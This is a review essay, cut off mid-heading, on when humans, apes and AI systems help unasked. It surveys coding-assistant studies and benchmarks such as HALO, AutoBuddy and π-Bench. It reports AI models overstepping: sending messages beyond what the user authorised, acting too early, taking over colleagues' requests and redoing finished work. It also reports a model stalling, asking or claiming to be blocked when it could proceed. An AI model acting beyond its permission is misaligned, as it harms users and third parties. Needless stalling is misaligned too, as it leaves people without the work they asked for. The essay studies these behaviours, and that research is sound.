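To help by giving information, an agent must recognise what its partner does not know. Townrow and Krupenye (2025), in *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners*, tested three male bonobos, Nyota, Kanzi and Teco. Each bonobo watched one experimenter hide food under one of three cups. Another experimenter, the bonobo's partner, sat behind a barrier that only in some trials had a window through which he saw where the food went. The partner then waited ten seconds, looked over the cups and said "Hmm, where is the" followed by the name of the food. If he found the food, the bonobo got to eat it.

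Each bonobo completed 24 trials of each kind. When the partner had not seen the food, the bonobos pointed sooner, and the odds of pointing were about three and a half times as high. In an extra test, Nyota pointed more for an uninformed partner than for an empty chair, so he was not just reaching for the food. The primatologist Catherine Crockford, quoted by Michigan Public (2025), called the experiment a valuable contribution and noted that the effect held in at least two of the three animals.

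The bonobo experiment is limited evidence of unprompted help, because the partner asked where the food was. He asked in both kinds of trial, so the question cannot explain the difference between them. The bonobo also ate the food, which makes its pointing closer to a request for help than to a favour. The experiment bears on whether an ape can notice that a partner doesn't know something, though that is also disputed.

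Tauzin (2025), in *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, proposes that the bonobos had learned when pointing was useful. In earlier practice trials, the partner always saw the food and produced it without pointing from the bonobos, so they could have learned that they didn't need to point when he could see. When he could not see, he found the food only a third of the time unless they pointed. Townrow and Krupenye had checked for signs of learning and found none. Tauzin replies with results from a different task, in which apes and human infants had to adjust their pointing without practice. Only the infants adjusted it to what their partner did not know.

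*Informing does not require attributing ignorance* (Royka and Santos, 2025) raises another objection, that the bonobos may have had no idea what their partner knew. A prisoner in a dungeon would point out the key to any passing stranger without considering what the stranger knows. In their *Reply to Royka and Santos* (2025), Townrow and Krupenye agree that their experiment alone cannot rule this out. A stronger test would be whether a bonobo expects an uninformed partner to look for information.

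In practice, the simpler explanation may be enough. As with the mushroom allergy, a helper can speak up without being certain, as long as doing so takes little effort.

### Guessing a goal from a partner's moves

Adults can infer other people's goals, so researchers can ask how much evidence adults want before acting. In *Help me help you*, Kumar and Steyvers (2023) had 80 pairs of adults play an online game with ten coloured blocks in three rooms. One player, the principal, received a goal, such as moving all the blue blocks to room C. The other, the helper, did not know the goal but could move a block or pass after each of the principal's moves. The players could not talk. Each pair played ten games.

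The principals made their goals easier to guess. For example, someone who wants the blue blocks in room C could start by moving a blue block there, or by removing a green block that covers a blue one. Both moves bring the goal one step closer, but the first is consistent with 6 of the 48 possible goals and the second with 12. The principals' useful first moves ruled out more goals than useful moves picked at random would have.

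Helpers were cautious. More than 40% of their first turns were passes, compared with about a quarter of their turns overall, and useful moves became more common as the games went on. Kumar and Steyvers describe an ideal helper in two steps. She first updates her beliefs about each goal g after seeing the principal's moves m₁, m₂ and so on:

P(g | moves) ∝ P(g) × P(m₁ | g) × P(m₂ | g) × …

In words, a goal becomes more likely if someone pursuing it would probably have made those moves. She then rates each move m that she could make herself:

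E(m) = Σ P(g | moves) × u(m | g)

Here u is 1 if the move would bring goal g closer, 0 if it would make no difference and −1 if it would set the goal back. Suppose she gives one goal a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4, and a move would advance the first but set back the second. The move's rating is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Passing has a rating of 0, so she should usually move.

Real helpers passed more often than the simple rule predicts, so Kumar and Steyvers added a version that tends to pass when the two most likely goals are about equally likely. Passing uses up a turn but lets the helper see another of the principal's moves, a benefit the simple rule leaves out. Kate could likewise wait to see whether Dan takes out the flour before she goes to buy eggs.

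The game isolates the problem of working out a goal, because the players already knew there was a goal and that the helper's job was to assist, and they were told to share the work. In a kitchen, by contrast, Kate must first realise that there is something to work out.

### Asking face to face

Everyday help among adults mostly follows a signal of some kind. *Shared cross-cultural principles underlie human prosocial behavior at the smallest scale* (2023) reports that in everyday interaction across several cultures, somebody signals a need for immediate help every 2.3 minutes on average. Such signals are more common during tasks like cooking than during conversation for its own sake. People comply about seven times as often as they decline and six times as often as they ignore the signal, and kinship makes no difference. These figures cover only needs that somebody signaled, so they don't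 show how many went unnoticed.

Asking also makes a difference among strangers. In a British field experiment from 2020, *Neighbourhood wealth, not urbanicity, predicts prosociality towards strangers*, researchers dropped things in the street. When they asked a passer-by for help, 82 of 174 people (47%) helped to pick them up, compared with 48 of 224 (21%) when they did not ask. They also left letters for people to find when no one else was present. People posted 56% of the letters left under a car's windscreen wiper with a note asking for help, and 55% of those left on the pavement without a note.

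It is harder to turn down a spoken request than to ignore a need when nobody is watching. Francis Flynn and Vanessa Lake, in *If you need help, just ask* (2008), found that people who need help overlook this difference. In three of their six studies, people predicted how many others would agree to a direct request, such as lending a phone or filling in a questionnaire, and underestimated the number by as much as half. Two more studies, in which people took the role of either asker or helper, showed the same error. In the last study, Flynn and Lake traced the error to askers taking too little account of how awkward it is to say no. When askers only hinted at their need with a look, they made the opposite error and expected more help than they got.

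Later work fits this explanation. *Ask in Person* reports two studies in which people asked strangers for something by email, where refusing is easy. This time the askers overestimated how many would agree. Zhao and Epley, in *Surprisingly Happy to Have Helped*, suggest another explanation for the original finding: people underrate how much others want to help. Both explanations may be partly right, but goodwill can hardly explain why, in one result Zhao and Epley cite, askers also underestimated how many strangers would agree to vandalise a library book.

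If people often agree to requests because refusing is awkward, some of them help reluctantly. Kate may buy the eggs because she could not think of a polite way to refuse. Someone who volunteers feels less of this pressure, so an offer is better evidence that the helper is willing.

Potential helpers misjudge the situation too. Across four studies, *Why didn't you just ask?* (2010) found that helpers underestimate how much embarrassment keeps people from asking, and may therefore expect more requests than they get. Together, the two errors can prevent help from being given. For example, Dan might not ask Kate for help because he thinks she would refuse, while she doesn't offer because she thinks he would ask if he needed it.

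### A need that is everybody's to meet

Kate may also hold back because somebody else could help. The psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané studied this in 1968 by having students talk over an intercom from separate rooms. One of them, whose voice was a recording, seemed to have a seizure and asked for help, but not from anyone in particular. Before the voice fell silent, 85% of the students who thought that only they could hear it went for help, compared with 31% of those who thought that four others were listening.

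Darley and Latané divided helping into five steps. A bystander has to notice the event, see that somebody needs help, feel responsible, decide what to do and do it. Other people can interfere with several of these steps, according to Ploetner and colleagues' summary of the research. If the others look unconcerned, a bystander may decide that nothing is wrong. If any of them could help, nobody in particular feels responsible. A shy person may not want to act in front of an audience. Pooled results from many experiments show that people help less when there are more bystanders, when the need is less clear and when the bystanders are strangers.

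Ploetner and colleagues tested whether five-year-olds help less in a group because they are shy or because they leave the job to others. The children nearly always helped an adult when they were alone with her, but did so less often when other children were there who could have helped. This difference disappeared when the other children sat behind a barrier and could not help. Shyness would have held the children back in both cases, so they more likely left the job to others.

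An overheard request creates the same difficulty. Kate can assume that Jon will deal with the eggs, and Jon might assume that Kate will if he knows she is at home. A direct request avoids this by naming one person. The same difficulty may partly explain the result of the street experiment, since a passer-by who hadn't been asked could leave the dropped things for the next one to pick up.

### Thanks and self-image

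Laboratory tasks rarely show how the recipient feels, because the person in need is usually an experimenter who must stay neutral. Workplace researchers have instead asked employees about help they gave or received. Lee and colleagues (2019), in *The benefits of receiving gratitude for helpers*, used daily surveys and found that helping on request was more closely linked with receiving thanks than helping unasked was. Harari, Parke and Marr (2022), in *When Helping Hurts Helpers*, found that help given before anyone asks can threaten the recipient's self-image, which may count against the helper.

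Unasked help implies that somebody has noticed a weakness, whereas a person who asks has already admitted to needing help and has chosen whom to tell. But daily surveys cannot establish that helpers get more thanks because they were asked. People may ask mainly when they badly need something, so the favours they request may be bigger. A colleague who fixes a problem quietly may get no thanks because nobody knows about it, as when Dan chops an extra onion for Kate without telling her. Surveys also miss every case in which nobody noticed the need.

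Experiments can remove the first of these problems by assigning help at random. *Here, Let Me Do It for You* (2025) compared children who received direct help, of the kind in the title, with children who received indirect help or none. The children who received direct help liked it less than the other groups liked indirect help or no help, which were about equally popular. Children thought they had needed more help if they had received either kind than if they had received none.

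The experiment varied the kind of help, not whether the children had asked for it, so it supports the workplace findings only indirectly. The comparison of how much the children liked the help also leaves out those who misreported what they had received, including 28% of those who got direct help. If they misreported because the help bothered them, the children disliked it more than the result suggests. Still, a helper who takes over a task can leave the recipient feeling less capable even when the task gets done, and people may welcome a hint or a tool more than having the job done for them.

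## Robots and AI assistants that help people unasked

Researchers can ask people who were helped by a robot or an AI assistant whether they welcomed the help. Researchers have also built benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, to measure how well AI models find and meet needs that a user has not asked them to address.

### A robot that waits, watches or joins in

In *Initiative in Robot Assistance during Collaborative Task Execution* (2016), Baraglia, Cakmak and colleagues had 18 people work with a two-armed robot to lay out objects on a food tray. The person and the robot could both reach the middle of the table, but one object always started where only the robot was allowed to pick it up, so nobody could finish alone. Each person worked with three versions of the robot.

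| | Helps on request | Helps on trouble | Helps ahead of need |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it acts | The person says "Robot, can you help me?" | The task has not moved on in the expected time | Whenever it can do a step without getting in the person's way |
| Its share of the moves | About half | Little more than the one move only it could make | About half |
| People who liked it best | 4 | 1 | 13 |
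| People who liked it least | 3 | 14 | 1 |

Pairs finished both tasks faster when the robot acted ahead of need than when it waited for a request. Acting ahead of need was not clearly faster than responding to trouble, probably because people move objects so much faster than this robot that its extra moves saved little time. Speed alone therefore doesn't explain the ranking. The robot that waited for trouble helped much as a toddler does when somebody drops a pen, but some participants called it "lazy" and "hesitant".

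This robot could hardly misjudge what people wanted, because it knew the finished layout in advance and every move it made saved the person a step. The experiment therefore shows that people welcome unprompted help that is almost certain to be right. Even so, when participants had to choose between letting the robot take the initiative and controlling it themselves, 6 of the 18 chose control. Being helped also took some effort for one participant, who deliberately slowed down so that the robot that waited for trouble would have time to step in.

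### Programming assistants that speak up

A programming assistant usually has to guess what its user is trying to do. For *Need Help?* (2024), Chen, Zhu and colleagues built one that could see a student's code and put suggestions in the chat unprompted. Each suggestion appeared as a one-line summary that the student could open, copy or delete. Sixty-five students each spent 20 minutes with this assistant and 20 with an ordinary chatbot, on tasks such as adding features to an online shop.

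The share of automated tests that the students' code passed rose by 12 to 18% with suggestions, depending on the version of the assistant. Two versions normally waited 20 seconds between suggestions, and 80% of one version's users and 90% of the other's preferred it to the chatbot. A more insistent version waited only 5 seconds and listed five suggestions at a time instead of three. It improved test results about as much as one of the calmer versions (11.6% against 12.1%), but only 47% of its users preferred it to the chatbot, and users often found it distracting or annoying.

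These results are good evidence that help can improve the work and still be unwelcome, but weaker evidence that the improvement came from the assistant speaking up. The chatbot could not see the code, so students had to paste it in and explain the problem. One student said the other assistant was better "because it had more context". An assistant that could see the code but spoke only when asked might have produced much of the same gain.

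Pu, Lazaro and colleagues (2025), in *Assistance or Disruption?*, compared three coding assistants that ran on the same language model with the same basic instructions. The first only responded to the user. The second also sent messages and edited code on its own initiative. The third did the same, but used its own cursor to show where it was working and kept conversations next to the relevant code. Eighteen computer science students used all three.

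| | Responds only | Takes initiative | Takes initiative and shows its work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds to make sense of a response | 34.5 | 19.8 | 18.7 |
| How disruptive it felt (1 to 7) | 1.6 | 4.6 | 3.8 |

The difference in disruption between the two proactive assistants could be due to chance. Students felt more productive with them, but did not finish the tasks significantly faster. Half of the students came to rely on the AI to write the code and mostly reviewed its work. One noticed "paying less attention to what exactly was being written", and others worried about maintaining code they did not fully understand.

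In a study by Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026), *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, 15 professional developers did their real work for five days in an editor that sometimes offered to improve the quality of their code. They took 45 seconds on average to make sense of a well-timed unprompted suggestion, compared with 101 seconds for a response they had asked for. Kuo and colleagues suggest that this was because the unprompted suggestions fitted what the developers were already thinking about. But developers may also ask for help mainly with harder problems, whose answers take longer to read.

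### When people accept an interruption

Pu and colleagues recorded 398 occasions on which an assistant spoke up or acted unprompted. Students used the help on 53% of them, ignored or missed it on 35%, and found it disruptive on 12%. They were most receptive after changing several lines of code (73%) and after running their program (67%). Just after finishing a block of code, they ignored the assistant about half the time, often because it only acknowledged the block and asked whether they needed anything else.

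Pu and colleagues expected students who stopped typing to have attention to spare, but the students said they were usually thinking through a problem. They preferred to try it themselves first and ask if they got stuck. The calmer assistants in *Need Help?* made suggestions during pauses, and their users mostly liked the timing, so suggestions during a pause may be acceptable if they are easy to ignore.

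In Kuo and colleagues' study, developers were more receptive to the AI assistant's suggestions after a commit, which is when a programmer saves a finished batch of changes to the project's history. They engaged with 52% of suggestions after a commit, but dismissed 62% of those that appeared just after they had rejected one of the assistant's edits. A developer in an earlier trial had asked for help after commits, explaining, "I separate writing code and optimizing it." Timing may not explain the whole difference, though, because the assistant offered a review after a commit but defended or replaced its edit after a rejection.

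An assistant can help more by delaying its suggestions, even if the suggestions themselves stay the same. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites a study by Al Awad and colleagues in which delaying code suggestions raised their acceptance rate from 4.9% to 18.6%. Over two months, the delay also cut wasted calls to the language model by 75%.

In a one-week trial reported in *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026), writers judged the timing of a suggestion by whether it matched what they were trying to do at that moment. They also customised the assistant's support to plan ahead for the help they would want. Such settings work like a standing request, because the writer decides in advance what sort of help to allow and the assistant only has to judge when it applies.

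### Hints and passing remarks

To decide whether to help, an assistant must also judge whether the user's writing was meant for it. Pu and colleagues' assistants treated comments in the code as indirect requests. Programmers write comments to explain code to human readers, but many also use them to tell an AI what to write next. Students used 69% of the unprompted responses to comments, so treating comments as requests was often right. But one student thought of comments as "helpful little notes for myself" and did not expect an answer. The assistants made a similar mistake with selected text, which some students highlighted only to concentrate.

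An assistant that responds to a programmer's private note is volunteering help, even if it correctly infers from the note what code should come next, because the programmer was not hinting. The programmer may reasonably see the response as an interruption.

A model can also make the opposite mistake and miss why something the user mentions matters. *ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 198 scripted conversations. One language model planned each conversation and another wrote the user's messages. At 624 points, the user had revealed a fact that implied a need, and the planning model wrote a marking rule before the model under test replied. The model under test saw only the conversation, and another language model marked its reply as a pass, a partial pass or a fail.

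In one item, a user asks what usually goes into a design review package for a small streetscape project that is 60% complete. The user adds that the drainage markups and some notes on design conflicts are unfinished "because the coordinator's out this week". The user asks only for a list of contents, but the coordinator's absence means that nobody is looking after part of the work and the schedule may slip. To pass, a model had to recognise and respond to this.

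Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model, advised the user to mark the drawings as preliminary, add a log of known issues, and warn the client that late changes could affect the schedule. The judge passed this response. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 received partial credit for a response that suggested a log of items awaiting the coordinator's confirmation but mostly supplied the requested checklist. A response with only the checklist would have failed the item, even though it answered the question.

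The user's remark about the coordinator may have been a hint that they wanted advice, or it may only have been an explanation of why they were in a hurry. The marking rule gives the same credit in both cases, so ProactBench measures whether a model acts on an implied need, not whether it can tell a hint from a passing remark.

The 16 models did much better during a task than after it. During a task, the highest pass rate was 73% on items in which a single fact implied the need, and 75% on items that required combining several facts. Once the user had said the job was finished, no model passed more than 37% of items, and 14 of the 16 passed fewer than 20%. In one such item, the user signed off by mentioning plans to load a hatchback with equipment for an event. One model wished the user a safe drive, while another advised packing the car in reverse order of installation, so that the equipment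 needed first would come out first.

Harfi and colleagues sorted 1,079 failures of this kind by eight of the models. In 44% the model closed with a generic pleasantry, and in 45% it repeated work it had already delivered. They conclude that models fail to offer further help out of habit, not inability. To show that people want more help, they gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the marking rules and had it rewrite its replies. Human raters preferred the new replies in 80% of 144 comparisons that were not ties. Because the marking rules also described what sort of need to look for, the experiment is better evidence that people like such advice than that models could have found the need unaided.

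### Preferences the user does not repeat

In *π-BENCH* (2026), the unspoken needs are mostly habits, constraints and preferences that matter to a longer job. The benchmark has five simulated users, including a pharmacist and a law trainee, and each brings 20 tasks to the same assistant. A user might establish a file format in one session and expect the assistant to follow it in a later one without a reminder. Across the 100 tasks there are 524 such hidden intentions, and each ends in one of three ways:

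- the model satisfies it without hearing it stated;
- the model asks about it, and the user answers;
- the user has to supply it unprompted.

The proactivity score is the share of hidden intentions that the model satisfies or asks about without being told. If a task has five hidden intentions, and the model satisfies two, asks about one and has to be told the other two, it scores 60%. A separate completeness score measures how much of a checklist the finished work satisfies.

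Among nine models, proactivity ranged from 43% to 67% and completeness from 52% to 68%. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 had the lowest proactivity, but its completeness was 62%, higher than that of four other models. It could do the work once the user spelled out what was missing. In legal tasks that involved handing over a matter, models completed 84% of the checklist on average but dealt with only 38% of the hidden intentions before the user raised them. They could draft the document but left the user to point out missing materials and follow-up work.

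Past contact with the user made models more proactive. Removing earlier sessions that a task depended on lowered proactivity by 9.5 percentage points on average, but completeness by only 2.5. Completeness fell less because users could still explain the missing preferences, though they had to explain more themselves.

An assistant earns as much credit in this score for asking as for acting. If it asked a relevant question about every hidden intention, it would score 100%, even though a busy user might have preferred it to check an old file instead. The researchers also count the turns in each conversation, but note that an extra turn may be a useful clarification rather than a burden.

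### Requests in the user's mailbox

An assistant that can read its user's mail can find needs that someone has stated openly, but not to the assistant. *AutoBuddy* (Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues, 2026) simulated a company with consistent records of its staff, projects and business, and planted 120 tasks in the mail, chats, calendars and documents of 44 employees. The assistant had to work out which tasks an employee still had to do, then do them. In the terms used for Kate and Dan, this is help on an overheard request, because a colleague has asked the employee and the assistant finds the message.

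The simulation computes the correct result of each task from the company's records and rules. In an illustrative task, an engineer must recommend one of several trained AI models. The model with the best score was trained on more data than the others, and a company rule forbids comparing models trained on different data, so the engineer should recommend another. An assistant that reads only the request and the scores will recommend the wrong model. A program grades the assistant by comparing the workspace before and after the task, so a report counts only if the right people received it.

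Seventeen models took the test three times each. The end-to-end score is the average credit for carrying out a task, with zero for any task the model never found. For six of the models, the results were:

| Model | Tasks missed, out of 120 | False alarms | End-to-end score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 | 12 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3 | 53 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4 | 7 | 0.65 |
| Grok 4.7 | 7 | 74 | 0.64 |
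| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1 | 13 | 0.54 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60 | 127 | 0.23 |

Across all runs, the models produced 1,663 false alarms, which are tasks they listed although the employee did not owe them. In 60% of these, somebody had already answered the request, and in 28% the request was addressed to a colleague. For instance, Claude Haiku 4.5 took over a request to restart failed jobs that was meant for a colleague called Emmanuel. Many of these errors are therefore failures to judge whether somebody else is dealing with an overheard request.

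GPT-6.1 Sol found nearly every task but stopped to ask a question, or reported that it was blocked, in 41% of those it started. AutoBuddy counts this as a failure because it authorises every change in advance. In at least some cases the model had enough information to proceed. It stopped in every run of three tasks about a risk register, while Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks in all nine of its attempts at them. In a real office, though, an employee might be glad if an assistant asked before changing a customer's record.

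### Seeing a need and having permission to meet it

An assistant may correctly identify a need and still have no right to deal with it. *HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a trip in a user's calendar. An assistant might check a list of supplies, find something missing, and look up who may authorise purchases. Its findings could justify a reminder to the user but not a purchase.

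HALO tests this distinction with 400 scenarios from the lives of 50 simulated people. Each scenario unfolds over four to six events, such as an email or a calendar entry, and concerns one of four kinds of need: something missing for a future activity, an activity that has stalled, a possible loss, or an optional benefit. The test stops after one of the events, and the model can then search the person's files and records without limit before taking one action or none. Every scenario includes a point when acting would be too early and another when it would be too late.

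Human annotators judged 8,000 responses from ten models. They sorted each into one of four levels, and then decided whether it was acceptable:

| Level | What the assistant does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Observes or looks things up, and leaves matters as they are | Reads a file |
| 1 | Draws the user's attention to something | Sends the user a reminder |
| 2 | Prepares something without committing the user | Drafts an email |
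| 3 | Changes the user's commitments or affects others | Sends the email or makes a payment |

In one family scenario, a stored authorisation allows the assistant to send a message that contains only the words "kitchen sneakers". The assistant has to look up this restriction, because the events do not state it. Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Opus 5.5 both found it and decided to send a message. Qwen sent the two words, and the annotator accepted its response. Claude added a name, a location and a request for Saturday morning, and the annotator rejected the message as excessive. The user had not authorised the assistant to pass on those details, although they may well have made the message clearer to the recipient.

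The two models had noticed the same need, chosen the same moment and acted at the same level, so a test of only those three things would not have distinguished them. When permission is unclear, an assistant can offer help instead of acting, for example by showing the user a draft. Such offers correspond to the lower levels in HALO. Of the well-timed level 3 responses that annotators rejected, 76% went too far. In three-quarters of those cases, another model's reminder or preparation had been acceptable at the same point.

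By contrast, 53% of the well-timed reminders that annotators rejected gave too little help. In one household scenario, GPT-OSS-20B suggested freeing a stuck panel and gave no usable contact for a repair service, while Gemini 3.8 Flash found the instruction not to pry at the panel and told the user how to arrange a repair visit. Overall, annotators accepted 59% of reminders from models that had read relevant records or files and 41% of those from models that had not.

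### Misses against false alarms

The best model in HALO, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave acceptable responses 73% of the time, and the worst, GPT-OSS-20B, did so 30% of the time. Of the 3,575 responses that annotators rejected, 61% came too early or did too much. Across all responses, including the accepted ones, models helped too late in 8%, helped too little in 7%, and wrongly did nothing in only about 3%.

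Wu and colleagues found almost the opposite when they tested AI models in teams, where most failures occurred because the models never noticed the need. The results probably differ because HALO makes the need easier to notice. It gives the model a short series of events that all concern one need, and its instructions call the model "a proactive personal Agent", while Wu and colleagues' models had to find the need among the team's other work. HALO's designers also chose how many scenarios would stop too early for action, and Pei and colleagues warn that the results do not estimate how often each error occurs in everyday use.

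Intervening more often can make an assistant better or worse. Pei and colleagues compared two Gemini models at the same 623 moments. The older Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened 29 percentage points more often than Gemini 3.8 Flash, but annotators accepted its responses 15 points less often. It gained 6 points from additional good interventions and lost 21 by intervening when it should have held back. In a similar comparison, Qwen3.8-27B intervened 27 points more often than the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, and its acceptance rate was 14 points higher.

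An assistant can sometimes miss less without raising more false alarms. In AutoBuddy, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the most false alarms and the most misses, while GPT-5.6 Sol had few of either. A model that reads a thread carefully enough to see that a request is closed will probably also notice the ones that are open. For a model that is already good at this, the balance between misses and false alarms depends on how much harm each mistake would do. A user may need only a few seconds to dismiss an unnecessary reminder but may find it hard to recover an unnecessary payment.

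AutoBuddy's end-to-end score does not penalize redundant work, so Grok 4.7 still came fourth despite reopening an average of 68 finished requests per run. In a real company, colleagues might have received dozens of reports they already had.

### Scripted users and model judges

A simulated user does not get tired of interruptions. In π-Bench, the user supplies whatever the assistant failed to find out. HALO resets the scenario before each response, so it does not test how a user would react to a poor reminder after dismissing ten others. The students who used the insistent assistant in *Need Help?* disliked it largely because the suggestions kept coming, which a test of single responses could not have shown.

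Simulation can also make needs seem clearer than they are in real life. A scripted user mentions a fact because it was written to imply a need, while real people mention many things that imply none. Some researchers have therefore turned to records of real work. *An Empirical Study of Proactive Coding Assistants in Real-World Software Development* (2026) presents a benchmark that uses developers' recorded actions in their editors, whereas an earlier benchmark used a language model to simulate them. Such records show what a developer did next, but not whether they would have welcomed an interruption.

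When a language model is the judge, scores depend partly on which model is used. Harfi and colleagues compared their judge, GPT-5.4, with the majority view of human raters on 45 ProactBench items. The two gave the same mark on 29 items and differed by more than one step on only three. GPT-5.5 led the next model by 25.5 percentage points on needs that arose after a task was finished when GPT-5.4 was the judge, but by only 8.2 points with Claude Opus 4.7 as judge and 5.0 with Kimi K2.6. GPT-5.5 came first with all three judges, so its ranking is more reliable than the size of its lead.

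In π-Bench, GPT-5.4 plays the user, grades the open-ended work and also has the highest score for proactivity. Experts and other AI models audited the judgements and disagreed with fewer than 4% of them, which makes serious favouritism in the grading less likely. GPT-5.4 could still find it easier to anticipate a user played by itself.

Pei and colleagues tested whether two small Qwen models could predict the verdicts of HALO's annotators. Even after training on 7,600 judged responses, the models matched the annotators only 55% and 56% of the time, roughly what they would have scored by accepting every response. Larger models might do better, but the task is also hard for people. Only one annotator judged each HALO response, so the data can't be used to measure how often two people would disagree.

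The annotators had broadly similar backgrounds, and none of them was receiving the help. ProactBench's raters also judged conversations they had not taken part in, and all its simulated users are American. Harfi and colleagues note that norms about unsolicited advice differ between cultures, so a reply that pleased these raters might seem presumptuous to a user from another culture.

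## Language-model agents helping one another

When the agent in need is a language model, researchers measure whether the work got done and whether anyone else suffered, because they learn little by asking the agent whether it liked the help. They also control what every agent reads, so they can distinguish help given on request from help that follows a message to someone else or no message at all. Two benchmarks from late 2026 seem to give opposite results. Most models in one usually leave their teammates' needs unmet, while agents in the other do each other favours they should not have done.

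### Work that is nobody's job

Wu and colleagues' Collaborative Intelligence Benchmark has 240 tasks covering eight aspects of teamwork. In the 30 tasks on taking initiative, nobody asks the model to address the need, which may be a colleague's mistake, a duty whose owner has left, or an opportunity that nobody has spotted.

The model under test works in a team of two to five. One teammate has a script of fixed lines, and other language models play the remaining teammates. Judging models label each message from the model under test, and the label determines the scripted teammate's next line.

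In the hospital scheduling task, the model prepares the next day's list for one operating theatre, and a colleague prepares the list for another. She has put a patient with a latex allergy fourth, although he should go first under the unit's rules. If the model offers general help or offers to look over her list, she says everything is fine. She hands over the list only if the model names the problem or proposes a particular change. Claude Opus 5.5 told her about the allergy and said it had not changed the list because it was hers. Once she agreed, it moved the patient to first.

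Every model does each task in three versions. It first works alone with all the facts, to show that it can do the task. It then works in a team where nothing goes wrong. Finally, it takes the actual test three times. A program checks the outcome, such as the patient's place on the list.

Five flagship models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic passed 73% of the initiative tests on average. Seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, passed 16%, and two of them passed none. Wu and colleagues suspect that this gap comes from training. Developers often train open-weight models on the output of stronger models, which passes on the stronger models' style more readily than their abilities.

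The models rarely showed the bystander effect, in which people see a need but leave it to others. In the closer study of six models, nearly all failures came from not noticing the need. When GPT-6 Astra found the absent colleague's order in the purchasing task, it noted that the team's procedure allowed buyers to cover for each other. After placing the order, it updated the queue and the log so that nobody would order the same goods twice, whereas Kate leaves no such record when she buys Dan's eggs without telling him.

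Models also take the initiative less often when they are busy. Wu and colleagues ran the same tasks on quiet days and on busy ones, when the model had work of its own, the workspace was full and routine messages kept arriving. Three proprietary models took the initiative in 92% of runs on quiet days and 72% on busy ones.

For six models, the researchers compared the lightest reasoning setting with a high one. The share of initiative tests passed was:

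| Model | Lightest setting | High setting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 87% | 97% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 80% | 98% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 73% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 72% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 55% | 61% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 52% | 27% |

Kimi K3.1 Pro wrote 26% more at the high setting but used its tools 54 times per run instead of 89, so it read less of the team's files and mail. In one task, the alarm on a freezer of irreplaceable samples still calls a laboratory manager who has left, and the university's buildings office has emailed to ask for a new contact by 16:00. At the lightest setting, Kimi read the email and sent its own contact details in all three runs. At the high setting, it opened other emails but never that one, and failed all three runs.

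Gemini 4 Argon improved for the same reason that Kimi got worse. In another task, a power company's email announces a power cut that would let technicians do overdue maintenance. Argon never opened the email at the lightest setting, but at the high setting it read the email and passed every time. Records of which files a model opened are better evidence of what it noticed than its messages are.

Every initiative test contains a real need, so the scores measure missed needs but not needless help. A model that repeatedly bothered its teammates about problems that didn't exist could still score well if it also found the real one and finished its own work.

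### Drawing out what a teammate knows

In another 30 tasks, a teammate knows the fact that should decide the team's answer but does not realise that it matters. The teammate will not volunteer it, so the model has to ask. In one task, an expedition must choose a field station for the night. A driver has heard a radio alert ordering everyone out of stations below a dam, but assumed it meant the power company's own buildings. Claude Opus 5.5 asked whether anybody had news of river levels, and the driver passed on the alert. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked only for updates, learned that the trucks had full tanks, and sent the convoy to the station in danger.

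Frontier models passed 88% of these tests and open-weight models passed 30%. However, the script favors specific questions, whereas a real driver might have mentioned the alert to anyone who asked for news.

A teammate may also hold something back out of embarrassment. In a task based on the loss of a cargo ship in a hurricane, a junior officer hints at worrying weather but will not share his calculations, because the captain told him off the last time he called. Opus first gave him reasons to call again, but they did not persuade him. It then offered to make the call with him and take the blame, and he shared the calculations. Qwen 3.7 Max gave only reasons, and the ship held its course towards the storm. Both models understood the hint, but only Opus addressed what was stopping the officer. Tests in which a teammate withdraws after becoming upset were much harder than the tests of initiative,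 and frontier models passed 45% of these harder tests.

### Unwilling to ask, or unsure whom to ask

In a large network, an agent may know what it needs but not who has it. In *DecArena*, Cheng, Rokhlenko and colleagues (2026) built networks of 10 to 1,000 agents that each held different software tools, or none. A task might involve running a short text through two named tools and combining the results with a third. Each tool had one owner, and no other agent could work out the tool's output. Agents saw only their own tools and could message only their neighbours. A neighbour could respond to a request by running the tool, passing the request on or rejecting it.

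Agents based on Qwen3.8-27B completed only 5.2% of the tasks. They might have been unwilling to seek or give help, or they might not have known which neighbour to ask. To find out which, Cheng and colleagues instructed the agents to seek help actively, return any useful result and avoid rejecting requests, but did not tell them which neighbour to choose. Success rose only to 7.8%, so unwillingness does not seem to have been the main problem.

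With three other models, the researchers tried two further changes. In one, they told the agent that received the task who owned each tool and how to reach that owner. In the other, every agent passed each request to all its neighbours. The share of tasks completed was:

| Model | No change | First agent knows the route | Agents ask every neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 12B | 5.0% | 33.3% | 56.2% |
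| Gemma 4 26B | 6.4% | 33.5% | 71.3% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 2.5% | 33.6% | 72.8% |

Telling the first agent the route helped far more than encouragement had helped Qwen, which suggests that agents failed mostly because they did not know whom to ask. That cannot be the only reason, because two-thirds of the tasks still failed, and all three models did worse when the researchers gave the route to every agent involved than when they gave it only to the first.

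Asking everybody worked best, but this does not show whether unwillingness or ignorance was the explanation. The researchers' program forwarded each request even if the agent would have rejected it, so it overcame both. Asking everybody also took many more messages, and these teams' efficiency scores were little more than half those of teams whose first agent knew the route.

Agents can also learn whom to ask. Cheng and colleagues gave agents practice tasks in which neighbours exchanged information about who had what, and let them remember which neighbours had helped before. With both the practice and the memory, Qwen3.8-27B completed 53.7% of the tasks.

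### Favours on request and on overheard requests

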